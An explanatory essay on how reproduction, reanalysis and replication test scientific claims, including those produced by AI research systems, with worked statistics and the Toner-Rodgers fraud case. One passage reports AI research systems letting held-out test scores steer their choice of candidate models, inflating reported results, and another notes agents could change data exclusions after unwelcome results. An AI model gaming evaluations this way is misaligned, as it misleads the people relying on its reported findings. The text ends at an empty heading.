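# Replication as the test of AI-generated scientific findings

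## What it means to reproduce, reanalyse or replicate a finding

Replication means testing a scientific claim with evidence that the original study did not use. Scientists also check each other's findings by rerunning the original analysis on the original data, and by analysing those data in other ways to see whether the result holds. These checks matter more now that AI systems carry out whole studies, from hypothesis to written paper, and can produce more of them than people have the time or money to repeat.

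### A proof and a drug trial

Mathematicians can check a result without trusting whoever produced it. They can write the proof in a formal language and pass it to a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small component called the kernel checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. *What is the kernel?* explains that Lean's designers deliberately kept the kernel small because a small program is easier to trust than the full-featured tool that mathematicians work with. The software that searches for the proof can be elaborate and unreliable. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, this software doesn't need to be trusted, because it must give the kernel a complete proof in the kernel's own language.

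Lean users do not have to rely on a single kernel to check proofs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can verify the whole of Lean's mathematics library. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones meant to mislead. For malicious attempts, it recommends that a person write out the theorem in a trusted environment, and that a separate tool then build the submitted proof in isolation and replay it through the kernel, an outside checker or both. The manual lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for this much care.

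A proof in this form is a certificate: evidence attached to a claim that lets a checker accept the claim without trusting its producer.

Whether the claim "this drug slows this disease" is true depends on what happens in patients. The same paper, data and code could exist whether or not the drug works, so no program can verify the claim from those files alone, and a checker has to observe patients. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that researchers in mathematics and program search can verify a candidate solution at almost no cost, often as soon as a machine has generated it, while in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The limited information matters as much as the expense, because even a well-run trial only makes a claim more or less likely, and researchers need statistics to say by how much.

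### An invented trial

Suppose a team recruits 212 people with a progressive disease and gives half of them a drug and half a placebo for a year. The team measures how far each person declines on a 100-point scale of daily functioning. Twelve people, six in each group, stop taking their tablets, and the team leaves them out of the analysis. Among the other 200, the placebo group loses 10 points on average and the drug group loses 7. In its published paper, the team concludes that the drug slows the disease.

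The effect size is the magnitude of the difference, here 3 points. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary, to compare studies that used different scales. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the standardised effect is 0.3.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the drug did nothing and the other assumptions of the test held. In the invented trial it is about 0.035. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the drug does nothing. Experts also get the definition wrong, and Mayo (2019), in *National Academies of Science*, criticised a major American report on replication for doing so.

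A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the true effect, here 0.2 to 5.8 points. If many teams ran the same trial and each computed an interval the same way, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true effect.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 100 people in each group and a true difference of exactly 3 points, the trial had a power of about 56 percent. A second team that copied the design exactly would therefore miss that effect almost half the time. With 250 people in each group, the power would rise to about 92 percent.

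### Three checks on the same trial

Much of the recent evidence about these checks comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a study of the credibility of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. The study received funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It began in 2019, and its main results appeared in 2026. By then, according to the Center for Open Science, 865 collaborators had evaluated 3,900 claims.

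SCORE's researchers sorted their checks by what stays the same and what changes:

| Check | People studied | Data | Analysis | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The same | The same | The same | Usually another team |
| Robustness | The same | The same | A different defensible one | Usually another team |
| Replication | Usually different | Evidence the original did not use | The same or different | Either team |

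To reproduce the invented trial, someone outside the team downloads its data file and code, runs the code on the data, and checks whether the result is a difference of 3.0 points with a p-value of 0.035. If the difference comes out as 1.9 points, something went wrong between the data and the published paper. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping as possible causes.

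SCORE counted a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15 percent of the published figure and any p-value came within 0.05 of the published one. This tolerance is fairly generous. A rerun of the drug trial that gave 2.6 points and a p-value of 0.07 would pass as an approximate reproduction, even though the result would no longer be statistically significant.

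The robustness check starts from the same file. A second statistician objects to excluding the twelve patients, since people often stop taking a drug because they are getting worse. She puts them back, and the difference shrinks to 2.3 points, with a p-value of about 0.10. A third analyst leaves them out but adjusts for how ill each person was at the start, and gets 2.8 points and a p-value of 0.03. Nobody has made an arithmetical error. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) makes the general point that there are different justifiable ways to analyse one dataset to answer one question. Here the direction of the effect is the same in every analysis, but its statistical significance depends on how the twelve patients are handled.

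Reproduction and reanalysis are both limited to the measurements that the original team collected. If by chance the drug group contained more people whose disease was going to progress slowly anyway, running the code again on the same data will not remove that imbalance. An analyst can adjust for differences that the team recorded, but not for ones it never measured.

To replicate the trial, another team recruits 500 new patients, 250 for each group. It finds a difference of 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 2.8 and a p-value of 0.26. This result counts against the published claim, because the new interval includes zero and excludes the original estimate of 3 points. But the new interval also overlaps much of the original one, so both trials are compatible with a small benefit. Whether the second trial counts as a failed replication depends on the standard used.

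The new evidence can come from existing data as well as from a new experiment. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, accept existing data that the original investigation did not use. By their standard, hospital records on several thousand patients who had already taken the drug could be used if they were relevant to the same question.

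Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as diagnostic evidence about the earlier claim. They reject the common definition, that replication means repeating a study's procedure, as "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". Suppose the inventors of a drug would welcome a positive result from a new trial of 500 patients but would blame a negative one on the dose. Then they do not regard the trial as a test of their claim, however closely it follows the original procedure. It therefore makes sense to ask the original team, before the results come in, whether they would accept either outcome as evidence about their claim.

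### Rival vocabularies

Researchers use these words inconsistently, and some groups have used them in opposite senses. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the history. From about 1990 the geophysicist Jon Claerbout required his doctoral students at Stanford to leave their work so that a colleague could regenerate the figures with a single command. He called this reproducible research. His group processed recordings of seismic waves and rarely considered collecting new data. In 2006 Roger Peng and colleagues, writing about epidemiology, reserved "replication" for confirmation by independent investigators with independent data, and proposed reproducibility as an attainable minimum where replication was too expensive or impossible.

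Other researchers never adopted the distinction. The political scientist Gary King used "replication" for everything. In 2009, Chris Drummond swapped the two terms in a workshop paper on machine learning, and other authors followed him. Barba notes that Drummond gave little justification beyond thinking the swap reasonable.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, also adopted the reversed usage in 2016, when it began defining badges for papers whose results others had confirmed. Under the first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), "Results Replicated" meant that another team had obtained the main results partly by using the authors' own artifacts, such as code and datasets. "Results Reproduced" meant that the team had obtained them without those artifacts. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the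 two labels would be swapped to match usage outside computing. ACM did not relabel the papers it had already badged, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 indicates a weaker check than the same label on a paper from 2021.

Even the corrected ACM definition of replication differs from the usage in other sciences, because it depends on who made the artifacts and does not explicitly require new data. A team that rewrote an algorithm from its published description and ran it on the same public test set would seem to meet the definition, but an epidemiologist would expect a replication to include new observations.

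The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, tried to settle the definitions in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The report defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies of the same question that each obtain their own data, even if the same investigators carry them out. It adds the term generalizability for results that hold in other contexts or populations, as when a drug tested on adults also works in children.

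SCORE and the Academies agree on what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean, but SCORE adds a third term, "robustness", for reanalysing the original data with different analytical choices. The Academies' two definitions don't cover this case, because the analysis is not the same and the data are not new. SCORE's researchers also use "repeatability" as an umbrella term for all three checks, which is unfortunate because ACM uses that word for a team repeating its own measurement with its own equipment.

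The Academies' two terms, with SCORE's third, make the clearest set. They specify whether a second study uses the same data as the first, but not how much else the two have in common. If one team runs two trials with the same faulty instrument, the trials satisfy the Academies' definition of replication but may both be wrong for the same reason. Independence is a separate property, and a check is more independent the less it shares the original's data, methods, instruments, errors and interests.

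### What AI research systems do and what they release

An AI research system carries out one or more stages of research and chooses its own next steps. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, lists idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, and making tables and figures as stages that come before writing the manuscript. The AI Scientist, the system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), does all of this, writes the manuscript and then reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference.

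Kosmos, a system for data analysis in biology and other fields, works for twelve hours at a time. In a typical run it reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). In Kosmos and most similar systems, a person still supplies the question or the dataset.

Most of this research happens inside computers, but researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected an AI system to laboratory robots that grow yeast and measure its chemistry. The Brighter Side of News article *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system generated 1,933 hypotheses and that the researchers selected some of them for physical tests. People still did part of the laboratory work.

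AI research systems often leave behind more complete material than human authors provide. A finding's evidence package consists of the code, data, records and registered plan that come with it, though few packages contain all four. For one of the attempts in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), the repository held the first idea note, the sets of hypotheses, the code and its outputs. A twelve-week experiment in 2026 produced a much larger archive, with 936 AI agents, run by 35 human laboratories, writing 936 studies. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that the agents released code and data with the studies and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

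Most of those studies concerned the behaviour of fairly small language models, which makes them unusually easy to check. A sceptic can often train or query such a model again and obtain new observations with some computing time, which is not possible with the patients in a drug trial.

Developers do not always distinguish between these checks when they describe their systems. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) present 86 machine-written papers on AI and call the results "fully verified and reproducible". Their audit reran the released code to confirm each reported number, looked for violations of the task's rules, checked that the cited works exist, and compared the written method with the program. This is a thorough reproduction with some useful additional checks, so "reproducible" is fair, but "fully verified" is a stronger claim than rerunning the original code can support.

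## Why a paper with its data and code cannot prove a claim about the world

Suppose the team behind the invented drug trial releases the paper, the code and a data file with a row for each patient, giving the patient's group and the number of points he or she declined. A checker who reproduces the published difference of 3 points knows that the number follows from the file. But at least five different histories could have left exactly that file behind:

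- The drug works, and the patients who took it declined more slowly because of it.
- The drug does nothing, and by luck more of the slow decliners landed in the drug group.
- The design was confounded, meaning that something besides the drug differed between the groups. Perhaps the drug group attended a clinic that also offered physiotherapy, and nobody wrote this down.
- The instrument was faulty. The nurses scored the drug group on tablet computers with a software error that added 3 points at the final visit.
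- Somebody made the numbers up. A few lines of code can draw a plausible decline for every patient from a random number generator, with the drug group's average set 3 points better.

The argument from here has four steps:

1. A checker who has nothing but the files must base the verdict on the files.
2. All five histories can produce identical files.
3. Any fixed method of inspection gives the same verdict on identical files.
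4. So a method that accepts the files when the drug works will also accept them when the drug does nothing.

The second step of this argument fails for a formal proof. If the proof assistant's kernel is sound, the theorem follows from the axioms in every history where the kernel accepts the file. In the drug trial, the files are the same in every history, so a more capable checker would not help, even an AI reviewer that had read all of medicine.

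Checking a paper's data and code is still useful. Forgers are often lazy, and checkers do catch copied rows and reported averages that whole-number scores could not produce. But passing these checks doesn't prove the claim, because a careful forger's files would pass too, and so would those of an honest team that missed a confounder.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

Expert readers faced this problem in late 2024. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a large, unnamed American company that had supposedly given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. He presented the study as a randomised trial and reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more prototypes.

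The paper persuaded people partly because its findings fit nobody's theory. According to Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, thought that AI might narrow income gaps, while his colleague Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, doubted that it would make workers much more productive. Toner-Rodgers reported that productivity rose, that the best scientists gained most, and that the scientists disliked the tool anyway. He presented the work at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, where it was well received, and someone cited it in congressional testimony the same month. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* says that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also referred to it.

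Doubts raised by Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who knew the industry, led to the investigation. He could think of only two American materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning. He wondered why either would keep such a success secret, and the technology seemed too good for its supposed date. He wrote to Autor and Acemoglu on 5 January 2025. At the end of that month, Corning filed a complaint about the domain name corningresearch.com, and the World Intellectual Property Organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Both companies later told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or given Toner-Rodgers data.

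In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper's withdrawal but, citing student privacy, did not publish its evidence. The repository that hosted the paper then removed it because of concerns about the data and incomplete requirements for ethical review, according to an editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company wanted to pull out. His former mentors had come to suspect otherwise, and his account is hard to reconcile with the denials from 3M and Corning. But readers cannot tell from the paper itself whether his account is true or he invented every scientist in the study.

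A materials scientist's blog post, *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, makes a good case that a careful reader could have caught the problem from the text alone. Almost every measure came out clean and significant. One figure reduced the novelty of alloys, polymers and other materials to a single similarity score, which would be very hard to do sensibly. The distribution of those scores looked much like a graph in a paper on drugs that Toner-Rodgers had cited. The mix of fields among the company's scientists also didn't match any real firm well.

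These are good reasons to ask questions, but they are a limited way to check a paper. The blogger wrote after MIT's announcement and admits the benefit of hindsight. Some true effects are large and clean, and a forger who knew more about materials science would have added some noise and left out the similarity score. The strongest public evidence, the companies' denials and the domain registration, came from outside the paper. MIT's economists have since discussed scrutinising students' raw data, according to Dugan and Lahart. That would make fabrication more laborious but not impossible, because data on 1,018 imaginary scientists can be as consistent as real data.

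### How far one positive result should move a reader

Files that cannot settle a question can still change the odds, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

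Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to statistically significant results. He wrote R for the odds before the study, which is the number of true relationships that a field tests for every false one. The false-positive rate, α, is the probability of a significant result when there is no effect. The power is 1 − β, where β is the probability of missing a real effect. The probability that a significant finding is true, which he called its positive predictive value (PPV), is then:

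PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Suppose one hypothesis in ten in a field is true, so that R is 1/9, and studies have a power of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 are true, and the studies detect 80 of them. The other 900 are false, and 45 of those come out significant by chance. So 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64 percent, are true. A reader who took "p below 0.05" to mean a 95 percent chance of truth would be far too confident.

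The prior matters most in this calculation. A system that can generate and test hypotheses with little effort can try many unlikely ones. Suppose that only one in a hundred is true. Testing 10,000 still finds 80 true effects, but also 495 false ones, and the positive predictive value drops to 14 percent. Ioannidis gives the more extreme example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. With a power of 60 percent, a variant that barely crosses the 5 percent threshold is still almost certainly a false lead, because its probability of being one of the ten has risen twelvefold but only to about 0.12 percent.

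So far chance is the only source of error. Ioannidis adds bias through a term u, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers nevertheless report as findings. They may have reported selectively, for instance, or changed a definition after seeing the data. Both missed effects and correct negatives can now turn into findings:

PPV = ((1 − β)R + uβR) / ((1 − β)R + uβR + α + u(1 − α))

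If u is 10 percent, the 64 percent in the first field falls to 39 percent. (The arithmetic of trying many analyses belongs with preregistration, which is the main defence against it.)

Statisticians have objected to the claim in Ioannidis's title more than to his formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, found his proof partly circular, because his model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Ioannidis replied (2007) that his examples gave findings anywhere from a 0.1 to an 85 percent chance of being true, and that anyone can put a stricter significance threshold into the equations. Both sides have a point. A result with a p-value of 0.00001 deserves far more weight than the 5 percent threshold gives it, at least if nobody cheated. *Are most published research findings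 false in a continuous universe?* recounts that critics have also called his assumptions pessimistic. His framework also sorts hypotheses into true and false, although many effects are better described as small or large. The figures of 64 and 14 percent therefore depend on their assumptions and are not estimates of how many AI-made findings are true.

### What an independent replication adds

Now suppose a second team tests each positive finding with new evidence and 90 percent power. The replication succeeds only if its result is significant in the same direction as the original. A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate splits its false positives evenly between the two directions, so a false finding has a 2.5 percent chance of replicating.

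In the first field, 72 of the 80 true findings replicate, and only about one of the 45 false ones does. A finding that replicates is therefore about 98 percent likely to be true. If the replication fails, the probability falls to about 15 percent, which is still higher than the hypothesis's initial 10 percent.

| Probability before any study | After one positive result | After a successful replication | After a failed replication |
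|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 98% | 15% |
| 1% | 14% | 85% | 2% |

A successful second study greatly raises the probability that a finding is true because of its likelihood ratio. The original result multiplied the odds by 16, which is 80 divided by 5, and the successful replication multiplies them by another 36. The replication also offsets most of the effect of bias in the original study, provided that the second team does not share that bias. If an unbiased replication succeeds, the probability that a biased finding is true rises from 39 percent to about 96 percent.

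Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, made the same point by extending Ioannidis's formula to several studies of one question. Suppose that ten teams each run a study with a power of 80 percent and that at least three get significant results. If the field tests one true relationship for every ten false ones, the finding is about 90 percent likely to be true. If it tests one for every 10,000, the finding is less than 1 percent likely to be true, so a little replication is not enough when true relationships are that rare. Moonesinghe and colleagues also cite a survey of genetic research which found that, of 166 reported associations studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

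All these gains depend on the two studies having independent errors. Suppose that a fifth of the false positives came from a fault that the second study shares, such as a badly calibrated instrument, and that the fault always produces the same false result. In the first field, a finding that replicates then has an 88 percent chance of being true, instead of 98. In the field of long shots the chance is only 40 percent instead of 85, because false findings were much more common there to begin with. AI systems may share such faults with the systems whose work they check.

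To a reader who was in neither laboratory, a replication is another paper with data and code, and the four steps apply to it as well. Replication therefore never gives the kind of assurance that a proof assistant does. But if the finding is false, two separate studies must now have gone wrong in the same direction. Toner-Rodgers could write whatever he liked about an unnamed company, but he could not have controlled what a rival group found at another one. This helps only if the reader has some reason, from outside both papers, to believe that the second team was separate.

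### Is replication the only ground for belief?

Several philosophers think that scientists have made too much of replication. Norton (2015), in *Replicability of Experiment*, denies that there is a universal principle that successful replication shows a result is genuine and failed replication shows it is spurious. Two of his four cases follow the principle and two break it.

Replication helped Barry Marshall and Robin Warren publish their discovery that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers. In 1984 the editors of the *Lancet* could find no reviewers who believed the findings. A colleague repeated the work in his own laboratory and told the journal, which published the paper shortly afterwards.

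In 1989, two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench, which became known as cold fusion. Norton finds the history messier than the usual account, which treats cold fusion as the opposite case, where replication failed and the claim died. A panel advising the American government listed five experiments that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not, which is hardly decisive. The panel's more developed reasons for doubt came from nuclear physics. The chemists had reported a billion times fewer neutrons than fusion producing that much heat should have released.

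In the other two cases, scientists discounted the replication record. Dayton Miller, president of the American Physical Society, repeated a famous 1887 experiment whose null result supports Einstein's theory of relativity, and in 1925 he reported a positive result. Physicists kept relativity and suspected an error in Miller's apparatus. Successful replications of trials in which strangers' prayers seemed to help the sick have not convinced sceptics either.

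Norton argues that an experiment supports a claim only against a background of other facts. Some concern the conditions under which the effect could appear at all, and others concern confounding conditions that could imitate or hide it. Repeating an experiment with other people, materials and laboratories tests for confounding conditions. It doesn't directly test whether the effect is possible, which the sceptics about prayer deny.

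This is a good objection to a rule that replication always decides the matter, but the arithmetic above does not support such a rule. Someone who gives healing by prayer one chance in a million should, after one significant trial and one successful replication with the error rates used above, raise that probability to about 0.06 percent. This is about 600 times the starting probability, but still low enough for scepticism to be reasonable. Norton would not accept this as a general defence, because he also denies that Bayesian reasoning is valid everywhere. *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction* argues against him on different grounds, saying that scientists use replication to decide which background facts are reliable enough to reason from.

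In *Why Replication Is Overrated*, Feest (2019) argues that repeating an experiment closely can at most rule out random error. Her example is the "Mozart effect", a 1993 report that people did better on a test of spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata. Critics suggested that any upbeat music would do, because it puts people in a good mood. Playing the same sonata to a thousand more people could not settle whether they were right. Other critics used different tests and did not find the effect, and the original researcher conceded that it was confined to the kind of reasoning her own test had measured. Feest calls this work exploration rather than replication. *The Role of Replication Studies in Theory Building* similarly argues that good replications require a good deal of theory first, and that aiming for them is misplaced in many areas of psychology.

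Feest is right that an exact copy of a confounded trial will often copy the confounder. If the second drug trial also sends the treated patients to the clinic with the physiotherapists, its success is weak evidence that the drug works. But the remedy is to run a trial without the physiotherapy or, in the music example, to test a cheerful piece by another composer. Either study would provide new evidence about the original claim. Both could count as replications under the broad definition that Nosek and Errington proposed, so part of the disagreement is about what to call such studies.

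Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science, argued in 2018 that reproducibility plays different roles in different kinds of research, and that treating it as an overarching standard can do harm. Some researchers study unique events or use materials they cannot obtain again, and she holds that such research can be made reliable in other ways. For example, in February 1987 detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union picked up neutrinos from a star that had exploded in a neighbouring galaxy. Nobody can repeat the explosion, but astronomers had good reason to believe the burst was real because separate instruments run by separate teams had recorded it. If only one detector had recorded it, publishing that detector's complete data would have been a poor substitute for the other detections.

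In the same year, Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith recommended triangulation, which means studying one question with several methods that are likely to go wrong in different ways. A drug trial, a study of people who carry a gene variant that mimics the drug, and an experiment on cells can each be wrong, but physiotherapy at one clinic could not explain agreement between them. Such agreement is often better evidence than a close copy of the first trial. Triangulation also supplies observations that the original study did not use.

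Using a finding successfully can also test it. A chemist who uses a published reaction as one step in making something else, and gets the expected product, has tested the reaction without setting out to. Most uses are poor tests, however. Physicians bled their patients for centuries and saw many recover, but many sick people recover without treatment.

Triangulation, several detectors and successful use therefore suggest that scientists need not repeat the original procedure. These examples are still consistent with the broader claim that a finding needs evidence from outside its own files, ideally with different sources of error.

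Strong theory is the real exception, because it can justify belief without any new observation. If established chemistry already makes a result 95 percent likely, a single positive study with the error rates above raises that to 99.7 percent, and few people would pay for a replication. Earlier experiments, many of them repeated, support the theory, but this finding doesn't need to be repeated itself. "Only" is therefore too strong for results that researchers had good reason to expect. Theory offers much less help with a surprising result, and sometimes, as with cold fusion, it is the main reason for doubt.

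## What shared code and data establish

Sharing a study's files lets a checker trace a published number back towards the measurements behind it. How far back depends on which files the researchers share. Suppose that an AI research system analysed the invented drug trial, using a language model hosted on its provider's computers to choose the methods and write the code. Suppose also that the team releases everything it has.

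### The parts of an evidence package

The raw data are the measurements as the nurses first recorded them, here every patient's score at every visit. A checker can use them to find duplicated patients, impossible scores and exclusions that the paper never mentions. Many teams share only a cleaned file with the excluded patients already removed, and a checker with such a file could not put the twelve patients back. Even raw data cannot reveal an error in the measuring itself, such as the tablet software that added 3 points to every score in the drug group.

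Processing code turns the raw data into an analysis file, and analysis code turns that file into results. Readers can check this code for differences between what the paper describes and what the team did. If a script drops everyone over 80 and the paper doesn't mention it, a careful reader of the script will notice. The code can't show whether that choice was sensible, or whether the team wrote five other scripts and deleted them.

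The software environment is the operating system, the programming language and the exact version of every library that the code uses. A checker who has a record of it can tell when a result has changed because a library changed. However, copying the environment exactly also copies its bugs.

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If a rerun with the original seed gives a different result from the paper, randomness in the analysis is probably not the reason. A checker can find out whether the result depended on that seed only by rerunning the analysis with others.

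An execution trace is a log of what a program or AI agent did, in order. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) ask for a trace that includes the prompts, tool calls, model, outputs and seed, and they don't accept a screenshot or a selected transcript instead. Such a trace would show whether an agent ran a test, got an unwelcome result and then changed which data it excluded, but it would not reveal another run that nobody logged.

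Prompts show what the team asked the model to do. Instructions to "test whether the drug slows decline" and to "find a significant benefit" may lead to different analyses of the same data. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which changing only a prompt's formatting moved results by up to 76 points. The model version identifies which model received the prompts. A checker can't learn from either why the model made a particular choice.

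### One rerun, from download to comparison

The checker downloads the package, recreates the software environment and opens the raw data, which should contain 212 patients. She then runs the processing script, which should leave 100 patients in each of the two groups. If 197 patients remain instead of 200, she has found a discrepancy before doing any statistics.

Suppose the count is right, but eight of the 200 patients missed their final visit. The script replaces each missing score with a plausible one chosen at random. She runs the analysis and gets a difference of 2.9 points with a p-value of 0.042, where the paper has 3.0 and 0.035. She then notices that the team left the random seed out of the package. The team sends it, and her next run gives exactly 3.0 and 0.035.

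By SCORE's definitions, her run without the seed was an approximate reproduction and her run with it was a precise one. An approximate match must fall within 15 percent of the published value, so the margin is much smaller in absolute terms for small effects. If the published effect is 0.2 points, a rerun can be off by only 0.03 points.

### How often published results reproduce

SCORE's reproducibility study examined 600 quantitative papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields such as economics, psychology, education and political science. According to *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a WesternU press release on the study, 128 researchers took part. Data were available for 144 papers, or 24 percent, and both data and code were available for only 20 percent.

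Miske and colleagues assessed 143 of the 182 available datasets, some of which analysts had to rebuild from original sources such as census records. They tested 551 claims and weighted the results so that a paper with many claims counted no more than a paper with one. About 54 percent of papers reproduced precisely, and about 74 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 66 to 80 percent) reproduced at least approximately.

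When both data and code were available, 77 percent reproduced precisely and 91 percent at least approximately. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset, precise reproduction fell to about 11 percent. This gap doesn't measure the effect of sharing, because careful researchers may be more willing to share, and a rebuilt dataset adds the analysts' own mistakes and guesses to those of the original team. Political science and economics also did better than other fields, and their journals were more likely to require sharing or to check results themselves.

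A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that the original claim is wrong. WesternU lists other possible causes, including incomplete documentation, a different computing environment and the checker's own errors. The larger problem is that so few papers could be checked. The 54 percent comes to about 77 papers, or one in eight of the original 600. Newer papers may do better, because the share of these journals that require data sharing rose from 27 percent in 2018 to 52 percent in 2025.

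Reproducing a result is also fairly weak evidence of whether it would survive other checks. The Center for Open Science reports that reproducibility, robustness and replicability were only modestly correlated across SCORE as a whole.

### Errors that reproduce perfectly

Suppose the drug does nothing, and both groups lose 7 points by the ninth month and 10 by the twelfth. The script finds each patient's final score by its column number in the spreadsheet. The drug group's spreadsheet has an extra column near the start, so the script uses that group's scores from month nine instead. It then compares a loss of 7 points with a loss of 10 and reports that the drug saves 3 points, with a p-value of 0.035. Anyone who runs the shared code on the shared data will get exactly the same numbers.

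The package contains everything needed to find this mistake, but a checker has to read the script against the raw data or write a new script from the paper's description. Running the team's script will never reveal it. The 91 percent figure should therefore be treated with some caution, because shared code makes agreement more likely partly by removing ambiguity about what the authors did and partly by making the checker repeat any mistakes they made.

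A lucky result can also reproduce perfectly. Suppose a team trains an AI model with a new method, using twenty different seeds. The method is no better than the old one, but the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the twenty runs will typically score almost 2 points above the average. If the team publishes that run with its code and seed, every checker will obtain the same score, even though the improvement would disappear with other seeds.

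*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes AI research systems making a similar selection themselves. Machine learning researchers normally choose between candidate models by their training and validation scores, and keep a separate test set for the final measurement. For the paper, experimenters gave finished candidates to the scoring functions of two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, and recorded which candidate each one selected. The candidate with the best training and validation scores was selected about 80 percent of the time. When the test scores favoured other candidates, that fell to 44 percent in one system and 32 percent in the other. Test scores were influencing the systems' choices, which makes the final score look better than it should. If the released package contains only the selected candidate, a rerun will reproduce the inflated score.

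### What AI research systems release

Ding and colleagues examined what a reviewer could inspect in each system's public record. They searched for papers on language-model agents from 2023 to June 2026 and added a few older or neighbouring systems for contrast. Of 125 distinct records, 35 met their definition of autonomous research. They coded 26 of these in detail, and 24 were systems that someone could run.

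| What the developers disclosed | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a person steps in | 21 (88%) |
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method for checking that an idea is new | 9 (38%) |

Only two systems in their full table release both seeds and traces, and one of them is the original AI Scientist. They also found no developer who had independently tested whether a system's novelty check worked.

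One person did the main coding, using each paper's full text and any released code. A second coder classified ten randomly chosen systems without seeing the first coder's answers. The two agreed on 90 percent of the released artifacts, but on only 60 percent each of the novelty methods and selection disclosures, and 50 percent of the autonomy levels. The second coder worked only from abstracts, which probably explains some of the disagreement. It also makes the 90 percent hard to interpret, because Ding and colleagues say that abstracts rarely mention released code, prompts or seeds. They treat the novelty and selection rates as rough indications, which seems right. With 24 systems, reclassifying one changes a rate by about 4 percentage points.

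The 83 percent figure for code may also sound better than it is. The survey's coders did not test whether any of the repositories still ran. And if a repository holds an AI research system's own software rather than the script behind a particular finding, a checker who reruns the system may get a different analysis and a different paper.

Ding and colleagues also rank the kinds of check that can stand behind a claim. They order them by soundness, and by how hard it is for a system to pass the check without being right:

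1. a formal verifier, such as a proof assistant
2. executable tests
3. a physical measurement or a simulator
4. citations that a reader can follow to a source
5. a proxy score, such as a reward from another model
6. the judgement of a human expert
7. weak signals such as agreement between AI agents
8. the model's own judgement

Ding and colleagues rank executable tests above physical measurements, but they apply the ranking to each claim separately, not to a system as a whole. In the drug trial, running the script can confirm that the analysis gives 3 points, but the claim that the drug slows the disease needs measurements of patients. They warn that authors often let the best-checked claim lend credibility to the others. The ranking has no separate place for replication by another team, which is a gap if it is to be used in sciences outside computing.

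Nine of the systems feed their results back into the next step, but only CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used a physical measurement to decide what to try next. Seven others rely on an internal score or something similar. For the remaining system, the developers claim a feedback loop that the released material does not demonstrate.

### Withdrawn models and missing attempts

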